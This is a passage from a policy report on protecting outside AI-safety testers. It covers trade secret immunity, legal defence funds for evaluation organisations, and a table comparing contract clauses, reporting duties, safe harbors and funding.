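The experts could be especially useful to outside testers, who often know one result but not what else the developer has done. The biologist could ask in general terms whether a model that gives a certain kind of help with its safeguards off would still be dangerous with typical safeguards on. If the expert said no, she might avoid a damaging dispute. She would have to phrase the question carefully, because the federal trade secret immunity in section 1833(b) covers confidential disclosures to lawyers and officials but not to technical experts. If the question needs secret details, she should ask her lawyer how to consult an expert safely.

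A lawyer can tell a tester which agency to approach and can answer a threatening letter, but cannot create a right that the law does not provide. A grant for legal defence may matter most to a small evaluation organisation that a developer sues for breach of confidence. Donors could set up a fund for such organisations and announce it, because a developer would have less reason to threaten a lawsuit if it knew the other side could afford to fight.

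### Comparing the approaches

The table compares the four approaches as they would work for outside testers in the United States.

| Approach | Speed | Coverage | Enforceability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Weeks, or whenever the parties next negotiate | A and C to E; B if the vendor asks | Good if staff can enforce the clause and a neutral reviewer decides quickly | Low, apart from legal fees and lost bargaining power |
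| Reporting duties | Years, because they need a law | Mainly C to E | Strong if a regulator can fine those who break the duty | Moderate for evaluators; high for the agency that reads the reports |
| Safe harbors | Weeks, once a developer agrees | Mainly F | Moderate for lawsuits; weak for suspended accounts | Low, though someone must vet researchers or hear appeals |
| Funding and support | Days for legal advice; months or years for grants and pooled funds | A to F for advice; mainly C to E for grants | Grants are binding only on the donor, and nothing here restrains the developer | High for grants and independent testing; low for advice |

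The approaches also affect one another. For example, an evaluation organisation can insist on a good reporting clause if it could survive losing the client. If it needs the developer's next payment, it will probably accept whatever terms the developer offers.
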